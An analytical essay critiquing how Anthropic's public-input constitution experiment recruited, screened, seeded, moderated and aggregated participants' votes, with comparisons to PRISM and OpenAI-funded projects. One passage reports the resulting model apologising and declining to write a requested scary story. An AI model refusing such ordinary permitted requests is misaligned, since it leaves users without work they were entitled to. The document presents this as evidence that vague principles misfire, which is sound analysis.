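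Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project considered recruiting participants through social media advertisements, opinion pieces in the press, or their own networks. They also considered snowball sampling, in which early participants recruit others, starting from groups such as Black in AI, LatinX in AI and Women in Machine Learning. After internal discussion, Huang and colleagues decided that a representative sample of the US population was a "reasonable and manageable first step".

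Each alternative would have drawn a different group of participants. Advertisements and opinion pieces attract people who already care about the subject. A team's own contacts tend to resemble the team. The affinity groups would have brought in people the AI industry has often overlooked, who could have spotted harms that a general sample would miss. But most members of such groups know far more about AI than the average person, and snowball sampling would have gone on to recruit their acquaintances. A general sample was the better choice for an experiment meant to reduce the influence of AI developers.

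The organisers hired PureSpectrum, a survey company that had experience of academic and policy research and had worked with them before. It recruited 1,002 adults to match the population on age, gender, income and geography. The organisers did not match on race because they relied on PureSpectrum's tools for tracking demographics, which did not allow it. They did not match on education or party allegiance either. The sample could therefore have met every target and still had too many graduates or too few Black Americans.

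Huang and colleagues also decided not to break down the votes by demographic group, because they wanted to protect privacy and avoid claiming that their participants spoke for particular groups. Both reasons are understandable, but a breakdown by age would have shown any sharp disagreement between older and younger participants about a principle. Polis's opinion groups don't show whether, for example, low-income participants were consistently on the losing side. The organisers acknowledged that a demographic analysis could help to ensure that marginalised people were properly represented.

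In their ethics statement, the organisers avoid strong claims that the input represented the will of the whole US public, but elsewhere in the same paper they call the participants "a representative sample of the American public". Readers are likely to remember the second description, which is accurate only for the four characteristics the organisers balanced. It also leaves out what happened before anyone reached the voting platform.

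### The two screening questions

Recruits first had to answer two multiple-choice questions. The first asked what they had discussed with friends or family in the last month, and the options were the economy, generative AI or ChatGPT, TikTok, the 2024 elections, or none of these. The second asked what news articles they had read in the last four months, and the options included generative AI or ChatGPT, food, the US economy, social media and music. The organisers then invited only people who had chosen generative AI.

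Huang and colleagues added the screening questions because, in pilots without them, participants were confused and submitted statements that had nothing to do with AI. Their example includes the words "I don't know if you're going on vacation but you know I". They had tried other ways of educating participants about the subject, without success.

That example looks more like the output of a phone's predictive keyboard, or of a person filling a box as fast as possible to collect a payment, than the work of someone who knows too little about AI. In the paper's appendix, the organisers describe the unscreened submissions as "spammy". If the main problem was carelessness, a question that tested attention would have dealt with it more directly, and would have kept careful people who didn't follow AI news.

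The screen was also stricter than the paper's main text suggests. There, Huang and colleagues say they removed people with no familiarity with generative AI by asking whether they had read news articles about it *or* discussed it with family and friends. The appendix gives the rule they used, which required *both*. Someone who used ChatGPT every day at work and had read a dozen articles about it would have failed if they hadn't also discussed the subject with family or friends that month.

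Huang and colleagues assumed that the screen "would not overly bias the resulting sample" because Pew Research Center found that 58 per cent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. Even by that figure, the screen would have removed about two-fifths of the population. The figure also measures much less familiarity than the screen required. Only 18 per cent of adults told Pew that they had heard a lot about ChatGPT, while 39 per cent had heard a little. Many of the 39 per cent had probably not both read an article and had a conversation about it. Awareness may have grown between March and the experiment later that year, so nobody can work out the pass rate from Pew's survey, and Huang and colleagues do not report it.

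An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 58 per cent of adults pass the screen and that 85 per cent of them agree with some principle. Among the other 42 per cent, only 65 per cent agree. The true level of agreement is then

0.58 × 85 + 0.42 × 65 = 76.6 per cent.

The organiser sees only the people who passed the screen and reports 85 per cent agreement, which is 8.4 points too high. The error is the share of people screened out multiplied by the difference in agreement between those who passed and those who failed. If only 18 per cent of adults passed and the other numbers stayed the same, true agreement would be 68.6 per cent and the error would rise to 16.4 points. If both groups agreed equally often, there would be no error, however many people failed.

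The organisers could at best use the Pew figure to estimate how many people they were excluding. Nobody measured whether those people thought differently. There is reason to suspect they did, since online recruits in some of OpenAI's grant projects were unusually optimistic about AI, and people who choose to read and talk about AI may be even less typical. On some principles, the people included could instead be less optimistic than those excluded, because people who follow the news closely may have read more about AI's failures.

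Pew found that awareness of ChatGPT was uneven. About 79 per cent of adults with a postgraduate degree had heard at least a little about it, compared with 41 per cent of those with a high school education or less. The figure was 78 per cent for Asian adults, about six in ten for White adults and roughly half for Black and Hispanic adults. Men, people under 30 and people in richer households were also more likely to have heard of it. Anthropic's targets could correct the balance of age, gender and income after the screen, but not of education or race, where the differences were large. The targets also could not make the people who passed the screen typical of their group. A 70-year-old who chats to friends about generative AI counts towards the quota for older people but may not share their views.

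The screen therefore improved the quality of the data but also changed the public from US adults to US adults who were following the news about AI. Arrhenius mentions, but sets aside, a second boundary problem about how much knowledge a person needs to qualify as a member of a political community. The organisers in effect settled this problem with a rather demanding screening test, which they adopted for technical reasons.

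The organisers might have let people unfamiliar with generative AI vote instead of turning them away. The nonsense in the pilots was in the statements that participants wrote, and the organisers already had moderators to remove it and a 30-vote minimum for adding a statement. Careless voting would still have been a risk. Huang and colleagues themselves recommend more teaching and more time for deliberation in communities with little experience of generative AI, and this would also have suited the Americans they turned away.

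### When a different sample picks a different model

How much the choice of sample changes the result is partly an empirical question, and the best direct test among these sources is *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). The researchers paid 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, to talk to language models. Participants saw answers from up to four models, scored each one, and continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest. Over a month at the end of 2023, they held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. They were encouraged to bring up their values and controversial subjects, where the researchers expected the most disagreement.

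About 10 per cent of the participants were not familiar with language models at all. Kirk and colleagues kept these people and gave everyone a short introduction to the technology. The participants' task differed from Anthropic's, since rating an answer is easier than writing a principle for a chatbot. Still, the study shows that an organiser can collect usable opinions from people who don't follow AI.

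To test the effect of sampling, Kirk and colleagues imagined a small group choosing one model for everybody. They ran the test separately on US and UK participants, whom they had recruited to match census figures for age, ethnicity and gender. In four versions, they drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 people at random from the national sample. In three others, they drew 100 people from a single group: men, white people, or people aged 45 and over. Each sampled group chose the model it rated highest on average. The researchers then calculated how satisfied the whole population would be with that model, and how satisfied people outside the three favoured groups would be. They repeated the draws many times to get a range of outcomes for each version.

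Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that the population liked less. Groups drawn from a single section of society also tended to leave everyone else worse off. In the US data, a group of 100 men did worse for the population than 100 people drawn from the full sample. The men were no more likely to reach any given level of satisfaction, and they were less likely to reach some levels.

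A more troubling result is that a group of 100 white Americans appeared to produce higher average satisfaction across the whole population than a representative group of the same size, while leaving non-white people worse off. An organiser who looked only at that average would have preferred the all-white group. Anthropic's experiment didn't record race, so its organisers couldn't check for a similar pattern.

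Even a perfect sample would have left many people dissatisfied. The most popular model among Americans had only a 45 per cent chance of being a participant's first choice when it appeared alongside three randomly chosen models. Better sampling makes it more likely that the winner is the true favourite, but it doesn't reduce disagreement about which model is best.

Geographic differences were large too. One of Google's models, PaLM 2, ranked four places lower among US participants than overall. A small version of Meta's Llama fell seven places in Asia, and a small model from the French company Mistral rose seven in Africa. Part of this may be chance, because even random groups of 100 people produced quite different rankings of the top ten models. The subject of the conversation also mattered. Zephyr, an open model, did well on controversial topics and poorly when participants could talk about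 anything, while Claude 2 did the opposite. The choice of participants can therefore influence the result through the questions they ask as well as their opinions of the answers.

These findings don't transfer directly to Anthropic's experiment. The models date from 2023 and had instructions to answer in 50 words or fewer, and all the participants were English-speaking online workers. Most importantly, participants chose between finished products, not principles, and people who prefer different chatbots may still agree that a chatbot should be honest. Most of Kirk and colleagues' participants thought factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were important, with average scores between 86 and 89 out of 100. The importance of a model reflecting their own values averaged only 54, and answers varied widely. As in the screening example, a biased sample matters little for principles that nearly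 everyone accepts and most for those that divide people, which are the ones that gave developers a reason to consult the public.

### Quotas, open doors and lots

Anthropic used a quota sample, in which an organiser sets targets for certain groups and recruits willing people until each target is met. For its 2025 survey, OpenAI also recruited participants instead of issuing an open invitation. The two main alternatives are to let anyone join and to select people by lot.

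| Method | Who gets in | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota sample | Willing recruits who fit the organiser's targets | Fast and cheap, with a balanced mix on the chosen characteristics | Recruits may be unusual in ways that the targets don't cover |
| Open participation | Anyone who hears about it and has the time | No interested person needs the organiser's permission | Enthusiasts and organised groups can dominate |
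| Selection by lot | People drawn at random, if they accept | Everyone on the list has a known chance of selection | Slow and expensive, and many people decline |

The survey from which Anthropic's organisers took their 58 per cent is a good example of selection by lot. Pew Research Center finds members for its panel by drawing home addresses at random from across the country, so nearly every US adult could be selected. It then adjusts the answers to match the population on gender, race, education, party and other characteristics. People can still refuse, and those who accept may differ from those who don't. But nobody can join by signing up to answer surveys for money, as many people in quota samples do.

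Random selection also lets an organiser calculate how far chance could have distorted the result. If 1,000 randomly chosen people vote on a statement and about half agree, the true figure will usually be within 3 points of the result. With 100 people, the margin is about 10 points. The margin covers only chance, so it doesn't include the 8.4-point error in the screening example. That error would stay the same size even if the organiser recruited a million people through the same screen.

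The wider margin for small groups is a concern for citizens' assemblies such as Frazier's, which has 100 members. Kirk and colleagues' groups of that size often disagreed about which model was best. Months of study and discussion may bring an assembly's members closer to what a larger group would decide after the same preparation, or may just make them more confident. An organiser could find out by running two assemblies side by side and comparing their choices, but this would double the cost.

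Open participation has the weakest claim to be representative, but it comes closer than the other methods to Gabriel's standard for a fair procedure, which included everyone willing to cooperate. A person who feels strongly about how a chatbot treats disabled users can join and bring others who share the concern, whereas under a quota or a lottery they can take part only if the organiser happens to select them. But a company's fans or a political campaign can also join and bring others, and trolls and fake accounts are much harder to keep out when anyone may join.

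An organiser can combine the methods, for instance by inviting everyone to propose statements and asking a randomly selected group to vote on them. Minorities and people with special knowledge could then raise issues that a small sample would miss, but they could not win the vote by turning out in large numbers. This would cost more than a panel from a survey company, and the organiser would still have to choose the population from which to draw the voters.

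## Wording the question and filtering the answers

People who passed Anthropic's screening questions went to a web page with the invitation "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" In the instructions, the organisers said they were AI researchers who wanted a chatbot to behave in line with the public's values, and that the results would help to train it.

The invitation narrowed the subject by asking people to think about rules for a chatbot. Someone answering that request will probably write a sentence that starts with "The AI should". They are less likely to write about what the company should do with its profits, or whether it should offer a chatbot at all. The organisers therefore needed few explicit rules to keep people on topic.

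### The seed statements

The 21 seed statements gave the first participants something to vote on. When Huang and colleagues left them out in pilots, participants were often confused and proposed things outside the subject. For the real exercise, the organisers labelled possible seeds by type and aimed for a roughly even spread. The types included good behaviour to promote, bad behaviour to avoid, threats to humanity and potentially controversial ideas. One seed was about obeying the user, another about the needs of marginalised communities, and another about protecting free speech even when the content might be harmful. Seven of the 21 came from principles in Anthropic's own constitution.

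One of these seven, "The AI should not endorse torture, slavery or cruelty", derives from Articles 4 and 5 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which prohibit slavery and torture. Anthropic's employees turned those articles into a principle for the company's constitution, and the organisers shortened that principle into the seed. Participants agreed with it, so it went into the Public constitution too. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) shows the company's version, with the article numbers, alongside the public one.

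### What the moderators removed

Moderators kept 275 of the 1,127 statements that participants submitted. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had agreed in advance to exclude statements that were hateful, nonsensical, irrelevant, badly phrased or duplicates. They also excluded technically impossible requests and statements about what the product could do rather than what values it should follow.

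The Collective Intelligence Project applied these criteria "unilaterally", as Huang and colleagues put it. Anthropic's staff therefore could not delete a statement for being awkward for the company, but the Project also made hundreds of decisions without a second opinion from Anthropic. When the organisers later merged similar statements, three people worked independently and settled their differences by consensus. The organisers describe no such check on moderation, and they give examples of removed statements but do not report how many they removed for each reason.

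The moderators rewrote statements instead of deleting them where they could. "Never sexually harass" became "The AI should never sexually harass users", which hardly anyone would object to. Their removal of "The AI should report illegal activity" is more debatable. They reasoned that the model was unable to report anything and that a new constitution would not change that. For similar reasons, they removed a request for the AI to keep up with current events and a proposal to keep people with criminal records from using AI.

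The reasoning is sound as a point about training. But a participant who writes that the AI should report illegal activity may also be telling the company what to do. Whether a company should tell the police what its users type is a serious question of values, and the organisers lost the chance to learn what the other participants thought about it. The technical objection also depends on the product, because an AI system with access to email could report a crime, and somebody would have to decide whether it should.

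The moderators were not entirely consistent. They kept "AI should be an ordained minister", which a constitution cannot bring about, and "AI should have emotion". They also kept a statement that the AI should be as smart as possible, which became a principle despite the rule against statements about capabilities. These decisions show how much discretion the moderators had, but don't suggest that they favoured one political side.

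| Statement | Source | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| "The AI should not endorse torture, slavery or cruelty" | Seed from Anthropic's constitution | Became a principle |
| "Never sexually harass" | Participant | Moderators rewrote it, and it became a principle |
| "The AI should report illegal activity" | Participant | Moderators removed it |
| "AI should be an ordained minister" | Participant | Moderators kept it, but too few people agreed |
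| "The AI should prioritize personal responsibility and individual liberty over collective welfare" | Seed | Moderators kept it, but opinion groups disagreed |

Participants can vote down a silly statement that moderators keep, but they can't restore a serious one that moderators delete. Moderators therefore have a reason to delete sparingly, although the more statements they keep, the fewer votes each one receives. Participants cast 38,252 votes, an average of at most 139 for each of 275 statements. With 1,127 statements, the average would have been only 34.

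Huang and colleagues report an average of 34 votes per person, and Anthropic repeats the figure, but 38,252 votes from 1,002 people is an average of 38. Perhaps somebody divided by the number of statements instead of the number of participants. Or the average may date from before the organisers removed invalid participants, since 34 votes each would imply about 1,125 people. The anonymised votes that the organisers released could settle the matter, because a standard Polis export lists how many votes each participant cast, according to the Computational Democracy Project's *Export*. The error is small, and on either figure the average participant voted on no more than about one in seven of the surviving statements.

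### Did the seeds change the result?

Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that their seed statements made a material difference, because 275 statements remained after moderation and only the first few voters would have been more likely to see the seeds. This is an inference, which the organisers did not test by repeating the exercise with different seeds.

The argument is reasonable for people who joined late. If Polis had shown them statements at random from the full pool, 38 votes would have included only about three seeds. But participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own, or on every available statement if there were fewer than 30. At the start there were only the 21 seeds, so the first contributors had to vote on all of them before writing anything. Later participants then read what those people had written, so the seeds could have influenced even people who saw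 few of them.

The organisers also credited the seeds with helping people write useful statements, so they evidently believed the examples affected what people wrote. The seeds might have improved only the format and relevance of the statements, but nobody tested whether they also changed the values expressed.

A comparison of the two lists shows that nine of the 21 seeds reached the Public constitution, either almost word for word or merged with participants' statements. Five of those nine came from the company's constitution. The nine seeds account for all or part of nine of the 75 public principles, or 12 per cent. This doesn't mean that seeds had an unfair advantage in the vote, because nearly half of them scored high enough to qualify, as did nearly half of all the statements in the pool.

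These nine ideas might have appeared even without the seeds. Participants would surely have objected to racism unprompted, and one did submit "AI should not encourage racism". Because moderators removed duplicates, a seed could also have replaced a participant's statement that made the same point. In that case, the organisers may have mainly influenced the wording.

The seeds matter more for what the organisers concluded from the vote. Anthropic reported that about half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. One of its two examples of overlap, a principle about human rights and discrimination, was a seed that the organisers had adapted from the company's constitution. The public endorsed it, but that is weak evidence that ordinary people and Anthropic's staff arrived at the same idea independently. The organisers had also written both of the statements that Huang and colleagues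 gave as examples of "conflicting public statements", one favouring the common good over individual rights and the other favouring individual liberty.

The public's principles also reportedly focused more on encouraging good behaviour, while Anthropic's concentrated on preventing bad behaviour. Eleven of the 21 seed examples encouraged good behaviour, so participants may have copied their tone, but they may equally have preferred a positive tone anyway. Only a trial that gave different seeds to randomly assigned groups could distinguish between these explanations.

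### The risk-prioritisation assembly

The Collective Intelligence Project's 2023 assembly with OpenAI relied much more heavily on seed statements. The organisers asked 1,000 Americans to finish a sentence about what they wanted to ensure "when it comes to making AI safe". The Collective Intelligence Project wrote 92 of the 136 statements in the final pool, and participants wrote the other 44.

This assembly also voted differently, using a platform called All Our Ideas. People saw two statements side by side and chose the one they preferred, and the software ranked the statements by their wins and losses. People had to choose even when they agreed with both statements, whereas Polis lets users agree with every statement. Huang and colleagues debated using All Our Ideas for the Anthropic experiment too, and built a prototype, but dropped it just before the launch. The platform would have given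 them a ranking of the public's priorities instead of a long list of statements most people accept.

Participants wrote all of the top five statements, although the organisers had written two-thirds of the full set. If authorship had made no difference, the chance of this would have been about 1 in 330. The winning statement was that "people understand fully what they are and how they work", with a warning about overreliance on AI. The next four, in order, were sufficient regulation, a group of controls against false information and violence, using AI to help people and not hurt them, and preventing its use for "subversive purposes".

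The Citizens Foundation, whose platform the Collective Intelligence Project used, concluded that the public had expanded the experts' agenda, not just approved it. The foundation has an interest in promoting its platform, but the result supports this conclusion and shows that seeding a pool with entries does not guarantee that they will rank highest.

However, the participants' statements may have won partly because they were broader than the organisers' seeds. The organisers had written the seeds to match possible tests of a model, such as whether it pretends to be human. A statement about helping people and not hurting them covers far more and gives nobody a reason to vote against it. The third-placed statement combined fact-checking, detecting hate speech, detecting planned and live-streamed violence, and refusing harmful questions. Someone who cared about just one of these could have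 chosen it over a narrower seed.

It is also unclear how much the opening sentence affected the result. Every participant completed the same sentence about safety, so they had little reason to mention cheaper or more useful AI. The Collective Intelligence Project's first listed finding was that people want regulation and reject a "Wild West". That may well be true, but asking people about making AI safe prompts them to think about controls. To measure the effect of the wording, an organiser would have to ask a similar group a different question, such as what they want from AI in general.

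As in Anthropic's experiment, moderators decided which answers remained. They removed "We(humankind) should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL" on the grounds that nobody could act on it. A company could act on it by not building a system, though OpenAI was unlikely to. Participants could therefore vote for strict regulation or for none, but not for rejecting the technology altogether.

The wording of individual statements seems to have had a large effect. The demand for "sufficient regulations" scored 66 and came second, but a statement that AI is dangerous and needs regulation like that for nuclear weapons scored 35 and came third from last. These are different policies, and many people may want the milder one. The gap between a statement about spreading misinformation, which ranked 8th, and one about disinformation, which ranked 35th, is harder to explain. Only disinformation has to be deliberate,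 but most people who worry about one probably worry about the other.

The assembly's finding that people cared more about good governance than about any specific risk may depend on how the statements were worded. The organisers sorted the statements into 15 categories and compared the average scores. Oversight, public understanding and governance came top. But the organisers had written most of the statements, and the oversight and understanding categories contained only five each, so wording a few statements differently could have changed the order.

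### Principles and cases

Participants in both exercises favoured very general statements. Most principles in the Public constitution are hard to oppose, such as that a chatbot should be honest, respectful, fair and friendly. Huang and colleagues take the high agreement as a sign that public participation in AI could "transcend partisan divides". A less hopeful explanation is that people agree on a general principle because it leaves open what to do when it conflicts with something else they value.

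The organisers had marked eight of their 21 seed statements as potentially controversial. None of the eight reached the constitution in recognisable form, although participants' own wording on conspiracy theories did. Nine of the other 13 seeds got in. Several of the potentially controversial seeds put one value ahead of another, such as individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Participants could not agree on whose good should come first, though they did agree that an AI should contribute to the good of humans.

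A hundred people might all agree that a chatbot should be honest and that it should be kind, but disagree about how it should respond when a user shares the dull first chapter of a novel and asks whether it is good. Fifty might want the chatbot to say plainly that the chapter is dull, while the other fifty might want it to praise what it can and suggest improvements. Their unanimous votes for the two principles wouldn't help the developer choose between these responses, so the developer or the model would still have to decide.

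Something similar happened with the models Anthropic trained. One of the public's principles favoured the "least scary" response. When testers asked for a very scary story about death, the Public model apologised and declined, while the Standard model started a story about a girl alone at home at night. Many of the people who voted for the principle would probably still want a chatbot to tell a ghost story to someone who asks for one, but nobody had asked them about that case.

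The public also wanted the AI to present all sides of a situation and to keep to the facts. These two principles conflict on a question about climate change. The Public model answered that it did not judge whether climate change was real, then added that scientists overwhelmingly agree it is. Some people will find this balanced and others evasive. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs between principles to the model, and that participants might agree on a principle but disagree about how to apply it. They suggest showing participants examples of a model's behaviour so they can see what an abstract principle leads to.

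Case Law for AI Policy, one of OpenAI's grant projects, starts from examples instead. People judge how an AI should respond in specific situations, and a model can then use those judgments as a guide to new cases, much as a court uses earlier decisions. In the novelist example, participants would read the user's request and judge possible replies. Their disagreement about honesty and kindness would show up before a developer had trained anything. Huang and colleagues cite this work as a promising direction for their own method.

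Cases have disadvantages too. A chatbot receives far more kinds of request than any group of people could judge, so someone still has to decide what a new request has in common with an old case. If participants approve frank criticism of a novel, it isn't clear whether they would also approve it for a child's poem or a grieving person's eulogy. The organiser also chooses the cases, and this gives them much the same power as choosing seeds. Asking only about novelists who take criticism well would produce a very different policy from asking about teenagers.

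A reasonable compromise is to have participants vote on a principle, test it on several difficult cases, and then revise it. "Not scary" might become "not scary unless the user asks for it". Huang and colleagues make a related proposal to collect principles at different levels of detail and arrange them in a hierarchy. This takes more of each participant's time, and the results are likely to show less agreement, but a developer would learn more from the agreement that remains.

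Results from another of OpenAI's grant projects are consistent with this. *Recursive Public*, a global exercise to set an agenda for AI governance, found firm consensus, defined as 70 per cent or more, on 307 of 389 statements. It reported agreement on top-level priorities and significant divisions on certain questions. The participants came through snowball recruitment and may have been unusually like-minded, so a broader group might have disagreed more.

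### Voting and discussion

On Polis, participants could vote for a statement without finding out whether others understood it the same way. One person who agrees that an AI should avoid harm may be thinking of bomb-making instructions, while another is thinking of hurt feelings. In a discussion, they could notice the difference and reword the statement. They could also learn facts that change what they want.

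At the roundtable that followed the risk assembly, one of the six participants learned that he could not teach a chatbot new traits by talking to it, because chatbots don't generally change as a direct result of conversations with users. He wished this information were easier to find. Anthropic's participants had no comparable conversation, and one of the principles they produced favoured the response that shows "learning from mistakes and improvement". When testers asked the resulting model whether it could learn new things, it answered "Absolutely!" and claimed to become smarter with more data. The Standard model answered, more accurately, that it did not change through experience. A short discussion of how these systems work might have led Anthropic's participants to word their principle differently.

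The roundtable also clarified the assembly's top-ranked concern, which had appeared in the vote only as the phrase "over reliance." One participant compared AI to satellite navigation, which has left people less able to find their own way, and said she could see herself becoming dependent on ChatGPT. Others worried about trusting wrong answers, or about governments letting AI make decisions for people. The Collective Intelligence Project used the discussion to define overreliance and recommend specific tests for it, which would have been difficult from the ranking alone.

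The six people in the roundtable were not a representative sample of the public. They had volunteered, and the organisers contacted the first few who replied, then interviewed them to check that they were serious and available. People who reply quickly and enjoy talking about AI may have unusual opinions. The vote was much better for measuring how widely people shared a concern, though the roundtable was better for finding out what they meant.

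Voting also prevents anyone from dominating a Polis exercise by talking more than everyone else, and a shy participant's vote counts the same as a confident one's. Participants don't face a roomful of people waiting for them to agree, which helps keep their judgements independent, as Condorcet's jury theorem requires. A vote needs no trained facilitators, so it is easier to run with a large group.

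Larger discussions are also possible. The Behavioural Insights Team, a research consultancy, analysed discussions from a forum on generative AI organised by Meta, the owner of Facebook. More than 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States considered proposals about how chatbots should offer guidance and interact with people. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*, on the second of Meta's forums, reports that the attitudes of people who used AI and people who did not were more similar afterwards. Anthropic's experiment turned away people unfamiliar with generative AI, but if discussion can narrow the gap between the two groups, an organiser has less reason to exclude one of them.

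Participants' attitudes can become more similar without becoming better. Participants might converge because they have learned something, because they want to be agreeable, or because the briefing material pushed them all in the same direction. To find out which, an organiser would need to check what participants had learned and compare them with people who had received the same briefing without a discussion. High satisfaction ratings, which the lab cites as evidence of the forum's success, don't show why attitudes converged.

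Discussion can be affordable even on a large scale. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) describes an online process that an organiser can run in two weeks with more than 1,500 participants for about $10,000. The resulting policy guidelines had the support of 75 to 81 per cent of people overall, and at least 70 to 75 per cent across groups compared by age, gender, religion, race, education and party. This doesn't show that the dialogue made the guidelines popular, since Anthropic's participants also agreed on most things without a dialogue.

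An organiser could start with a vote and save discussion for the statements that need it. On Polis, these would include statements that divide people or that many mark "Pass / Unsure", which may be a sign of unclear wording. Huang and colleagues did not analyse the passes but released the data so that others could. Participants could then discuss the difficult statements using concrete cases and vote again. The organiser would still have to choose the cases and write the briefing, and should publish both so that critics can check them for slant.

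## Combining the votes

Anthropic's organisers ended the public stage with 38,252 votes on 275 statements and needed a rule for turning them into a list of principles. They looked for statements with support across differing groups of participants, an approach known as bridging. They could also have kept every statement that a majority supported, or ranked the statements by total agreement and stopped at some number. Polis calculates a bridging score automatically, and its developers had made most of the choices behind that calculation years earlier.

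### How Polis finds opinion groups

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) describe in *Polis* how their platform combines votes. The software starts with a table that has a row for each participant and a column for each statement, and records agreement as +1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Most cells are empty because few people vote on everything, so the software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It removes anyone who voted on fewer than seven statements, a minimum that Small and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary. In Anthropic's experiment, 1,002 participants and 275 statements made a table of 275,550 cells. Real votes could fill at most 14 per cent of them, so averages had to fill the rest.

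The table has 275 columns, so each participant has a position in a 275-dimensional space. Principal components analysis reduces this to a flat map. It finds the direction along which participants differ most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining difference. Polis ignores the rest. People who cast few votes land near the centre because their rows are mostly averages. To correct this, Polis moves each person outwards by a factor of √(C/Cp), where C is the number of statements and Cp is the number that person voted on. For someone who voted on 38 of 275 statements, the factor is about 2.7. Small and colleagues also reported a bug that almost cancelled the correction in heavily moderated conversations. Moderators removed three-quarters of the submissions in Anthropic's experiment, so the bug would have mattered there if it was still present in 2023.

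The last step is k-means clustering, which divides the people on the map into k groups. The software places k centres on the map, assigns everyone to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Polis tries two, three, four and five groups and keeps the number with the highest silhouette coefficient, which measures how close people are to their own group compared with the others.

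In 2015, facilitators in Taiwan used Polis to discuss how the government should regulate Uber. After moderation, the conversation had 1,238 participants and 98 statements, and the software found one group that favoured Uber and one that opposed it. The first axis of the map captured 22 per cent of the variation in people's votes and the second captured 6.2 per cent, leaving out more than 70 per cent. The map showed the main disagreement clearly, but people who disagreed on other issues could easily end up in the same group.

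The software also found two groups in Anthropic's experiment. Before the organisers removed invalid participants, one had 708 members and the other 386. Polis always divides participants into at least two groups, even when they agree about nearly everything, so this result does not show that the American public has two camps on chatbot behaviour.

The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* presents the groups mainly as a way to help participants see where they stand, what other people think and where there is common ground. Rough groupings are good enough for that. Anthropic's organisers used the groups to help decide which statements would train a model, which is a more demanding use.

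### Multiplying the groups' support

Polis's bridging score is called group-aware consensus, or GAC. For a statement s, it is

GAC(s) = ∏ P(agree | g, s),

where P(agree | g, s) is the estimated chance that a random member of group g agrees with the statement, and the symbol ∏ means that the software multiplies these chances together for all the groups. A score of 1 means that everyone in every group agrees. If nobody in one of the groups agrees, the score is 0, however popular the statement is elsewhere.

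The software estimates each chance as (agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2). The added numbers stop a handful of early votes from producing an extreme result. For example, if all seven members of a group who have seen a statement agree with it, the estimate is 8/9, or 89 per cent, rather than 100. With 60 agreements out of 70 votes, the adjustment lowers the figure by only one percentage point.

"All votes" includes passes, so a pass lowers the score as much as a disagreement. If three-quarters of each group agree with a statement and the rest pass because they are unsure, it scores 0.56, although nobody objected. If 86 per cent of each group agree and 14 per cent are strongly opposed, it scores 0.74.

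A made-up example with two groups, one of 800 people and one of 200, shows how GAC differs from counting total votes.

| Statement | Support in group of 800 | Support in group of 200 | Total support | GAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100% | 50% | 90% | 0.50 |
| Y | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |

Statement X has more supporters, but half of the smaller group does not accept it. Anthropic's organisers kept statements that scored about 0.723 or more, so they would have kept Y and dropped X.

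### Why not let the majority decide?

Aviv Ovadya and Luke Thorburn wrote about such rules in 2023 and called them bridging-based ranking. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) uses their term for the method on Polis and a similar platform, Remesh, where a statement ranks highly if it has high approval in every cluster of users. The main argument for bridging is that it protects minorities. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Models*, which offers the method to other groups that want to shape a model, contrasts it with majority rule, "where 51% overrules 49%".

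The danger is greatest when the same people lose every time. If the 708 people in Anthropic's larger group had all voted together, they could have won every contested statement, and the votes of the other 386 would have had no effect. Huang and colleagues also had a practical reason to avoid this, because they thought that people who felt unrepresented might reject the principles and that broad consensus was crucial to the attempt's legitimacy.

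The drawback is that a fairly small group can block a principle that most people want, even though the group does not get its own principle either. When the constitution does not address an issue, the chatbot's behaviour depends on its other principles and the rest of its training, which the developer controls. A rule that makes it hard for the public to agree on anything contentious therefore leaves more of the contentious decisions to the company.

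The organisers adopted GAC because it came with Polis, the platform they chose, and not because they had compared counting rules. Huang and colleagues write that the Collective Intelligence Project had already used Polis in its alignment assemblies, and that Anthropic had worked with the Polis team on a study of language models. They considered All Our Ideas and Remesh but did not explore them systematically, because they felt they could do more thoughtful research in close collaboration with people they knew. This was a sensible way to reduce the risk of technical trouble. If the last-minute argument inside the team had gone the other way, the experiment would have used All Our Ideas, which has no opinion groups and therefore no GAC.

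### Where the cut-off came from

GAC ranks statements but doesn't determine how many to keep. Huang and colleagues chose to match Anthropic's own constitution, in which they counted 95 distinct ideas. They went down the public's statements from the highest score until they had collected the same number of distinct ideas. Two people separately broke the statements down into ideas and settled their differences by consensus. The last statement they needed scored 0.723, which became the cut-off.

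The organisers set the agreement cut-off at 0.723 to match the number of ideas in the constitution written by Anthropic's employees, not because any theory of democracy justifies that figure. If the employees' constitution had contained 60 ideas, the public's would have had 60 too, and the cut-off would have been higher. The organisers had also considered matching the number of principles in the company's constitution, which was 58, or keeping every statement and having training draw on the higher-scoring ones more often, which would have avoided a sharp cut-off. They wanted the two constitutions to be comparable, and they feared that the training method might fail on a list of a very different length. These are good reasons for a controlled experiment, but they meant that the company's document determined how many of the public's ideas were included.

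The 0.723 cut-off guarantees that at least 72.3 per cent of each group agreed with any statement that passed, because no group's support can exceed 100 per cent. It also limits how much difference bridging could have made. Suppose that both of Anthropic's groups voted at the same rate, so that the larger one cast about 65 per cent of the votes. Any statement with less than 82 per cent support overall would then have failed, and any with more than about 90 per cent would have passed, so the division into groups could have changed the result only for statements in between. There were probably many of these, since the median score for all statements was 0.70, just below the cut-off.

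The number of groups also matters, because each extra group multiplies the result by another number below 1. The next table uses invented figures and assumes equal support in all groups.

| Number of groups | GAC with 90% support in each | Support needed in each to reach 0.723 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 85.0% |
| 3 | 0.73 | 89.8% |
| 4 | 0.66 | 92.2% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 93.7% |

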